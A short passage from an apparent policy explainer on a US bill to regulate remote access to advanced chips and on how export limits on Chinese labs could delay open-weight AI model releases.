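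The act would let the US Commerce Department regulate this remote access. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, the law firm Latham & Watkins reported. It was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). On November 16, the US government separately announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

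These rules would do little to stop a reckless group outside China from renting 18 chips. They could have more effect on the Chinese companies that train the leading open-weight models. If those companies had less compute and the lag grew from four months to eight, everyone who relies on downloading models would get each new capability four months later.
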